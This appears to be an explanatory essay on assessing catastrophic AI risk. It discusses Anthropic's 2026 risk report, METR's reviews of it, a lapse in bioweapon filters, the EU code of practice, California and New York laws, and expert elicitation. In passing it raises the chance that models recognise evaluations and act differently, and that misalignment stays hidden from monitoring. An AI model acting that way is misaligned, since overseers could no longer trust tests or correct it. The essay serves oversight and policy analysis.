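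Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 0.25. Each line of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the model is aligned as if it isn't. The odds then fall to

$$\frac{0.25}{3\times3\times3\times3} \approx 0.003$$

which is a probability of about 0.3%. But if all four depend on one assumption, for example that models behave the same whether or not they recognise a test, they may be worth little more than one. A single line of evidence would leave the probability at about 8%. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes among the report's limitations, so this isn't a remote concern.

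The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude might well find errors in the reasoning, but its opinion is weak evidence about whether it is aligned.

#### Eleven months without a safeguard

A risk estimate can also be wrong because a safeguard isn't running. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons hadn't covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges during that time.

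ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for chemical and biological weapons that aren't novel. Testing the filters on more dangerous prompts wouldn't have revealed the gap, because the fault was in where the filters ran. A company could find such gaps by regularly sending harmless test prompts through every route to its models and checking that the filters respond.

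### The same conclusion with less confidence

METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

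It is consistent to accept a rating and reject the confidence behind it. In a simple model,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{able to cause it}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions hold. Two assessors might agree about capabilities and safeguards but disagree about misalignment, as in these invented figures:

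| Model and assessor | Misaligned | Able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, optimist | 1% | 1% | 40% | 0.004% |
| Current model, pessimist | 50% | 1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| More capable model, optimist | 1% | 50% | 40% | 0.2% |
| More capable model, pessimist | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Both assessors might call the current risk low, though 0.2% is high for a catastrophe. Once models become more capable, their limited ability no longer reduces the risk, and the assessors' disagreement about misalignment becomes a disagreement about whether the risk is 0.2% or 10%. A rating that depends on weak capabilities therefore needs an expiry date, or at least a statement of which new ability would invalidate it.

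Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any conclusions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes rules on how the company selects external reviewers and what access they get. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, request reviews and approve the reviewers.

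#### A survey of 16 employees

In May, METR had reached a similarly split verdict on the claim in Anthropic's February report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the usual tests were saturated. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't replace a researcher, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of similar employees who disagreed would extend up to 19%. A larger survey would measure employees' opinions more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether those opinions were right.

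Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in a key field.

A period without incidents can support a low risk rating, but how strongly depends on the kind of incident. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on Opus 4.6, it drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without major incidents. If catastrophes occurred at a constant rate, six weeks without one would show only that they happen less than about once every two weeks, at 95% confidence. The absence of smaller incidents is more informative if a dangerous model would cause them often and someone would notice them.

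In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She wants companies and evaluators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and also judge the evaluators. She accepts that perfect transparency isn't possible, since some evidence would help competitors or attackers.

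### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company becomes concerned when progress is twice as fast as before AI began to accelerate it, because safeguards might not keep up. In August it said its models hadn't reached that point, but that it was less confident of this than before. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

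METR then got access to internal data. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

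Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A measured doubling doesn't show whether the threshold has been met, because the threshold compares progress with how fast the same research would have gone without AI, and nobody did the research that way. Suppose progress is twice as fast as in the earlier period, when AI was already making research 10% faster. If extra computing power and staff explain none of the increase, AI now speeds up research by a factor of 2.2. If they explain a factor of 1.4, the AI speed-up is 2 × 1.1 / 1.4, or about 1.6, which is below the threshold. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be faster than progress on research that is harder to define or check.

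METR says that much of its evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure even in public models.

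#### When to act on weak evidence

Waiting for a conclusive measurement makes sense if the measurement will arrive in time and mistakes are reversible. Neither is likely here. A precaution is worth its cost $C$ if

$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much it reduces the probability of a harm and $L$ is the size of that harm. Suppose a filter costs €20 million a year and might prevent a disaster that would cost €500 billion. It pays for itself if it reduces the yearly probability by more than 0.004 percentage points. If an assessor thinks 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 points equally plausible, the average is 0.037, and the company should install the filter without waiting to find out which is right.

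This doesn't justify every precaution. One that cost €20 billion a year would have to reduce the probability by more than four percentage points. Precautions can also cause harm, for example when a filter stops a vaccine researcher from getting an answer.

Anthropic was right to let an expected doubling count towards its threshold, because it might have little time left to respond once it observed one. But a company can easily revise its expectations when they become inconvenient. A sensible rule would let companies add safeguards based on expectations alone, but require observed evidence, checked by outsiders, before they could remove them.

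### The EU code and two state laws

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter for the most capable general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet the AI Act's obligations for those models. These obligations are separate from the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Signatories assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

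For each risk, developers estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. They also define in advance what level of risk they accept, with an "appropriate" safety margin that accounts for uncertainty. The chapter lists several sources of uncertainty, including tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the accuracy of similar past assessments, improvements after the assessment, and ways around the safeguards.

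Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system can compare just its best estimate of the risk with its limit. A signatory of the code has to allow for the risk being higher than its best estimate, although it chooses the size of the margin.

Signatories also run lighter tests at set points in development, monitor models after release and give independent evaluators access. They update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. The full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

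California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more concerned with publication. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish:

- a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduce that risk and use outside evaluators
- a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part

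They also send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers above the $500 million threshold to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

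Neither state sets a maximum risk or requires a range around a risk estimate. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published a risk estimate of "very low" while its staff privately considered the evidence inconclusive might have trouble relying on that exception.

### Expert estimates and false precision

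When a company has no frequency data, it can ask experts for probabilities. In structured expert elicitation, each expert first gives a private estimate with a lowest and highest plausible value. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates privately, and the organisers combine the results. Keeping the estimates private makes the experts less likely to defer to the most senior person.

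The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar survey in 2025 with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if there were also strong safeguards on AI models and DNA orders. The comparison is probably more useful than any single estimate, because it suggests that the safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

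Critics object that such numbers look more precise than they are. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the average is 2.3%, almost eight times higher. A report that gave only the average would hide both the effect of that choice and the thousandfold disagreement among the experts.

Quantitative risk models break a scenario into factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how many would succeed with a model's help and how much damage they would do. The uncertainty grows with every factor. If four factors each have a tenfold range, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product has a hundredfold range. If the same mistaken belief affects all four, the range could be 10,000-fold.

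But words have the same problem and make it harder to notice. On the scale used by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, "very unlikely" means any probability up to 10%, which would be alarming for a catastrophe. The IPCC also reports confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood, which would suit a case like METR's, where the best guess is "low" and confidence in the evidence is poor. A company could avoid much of the false precision by publishing every expert's range, the method of combining them and the assumptions that mattered most. Even then, it shouldn't release a model just because the calculated risk was 0.09% and its limit was 0.1%.

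People can check the forecasts that a catastrophe forecast depends on, even though they can't check the catastrophe forecast itself in time to use the answer. For example, most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. Developers could ask their experts for similar short-term predictions before each risk report, calculate Brier scores for them, and publish the scores next to the experts' estimates of catastrophe.
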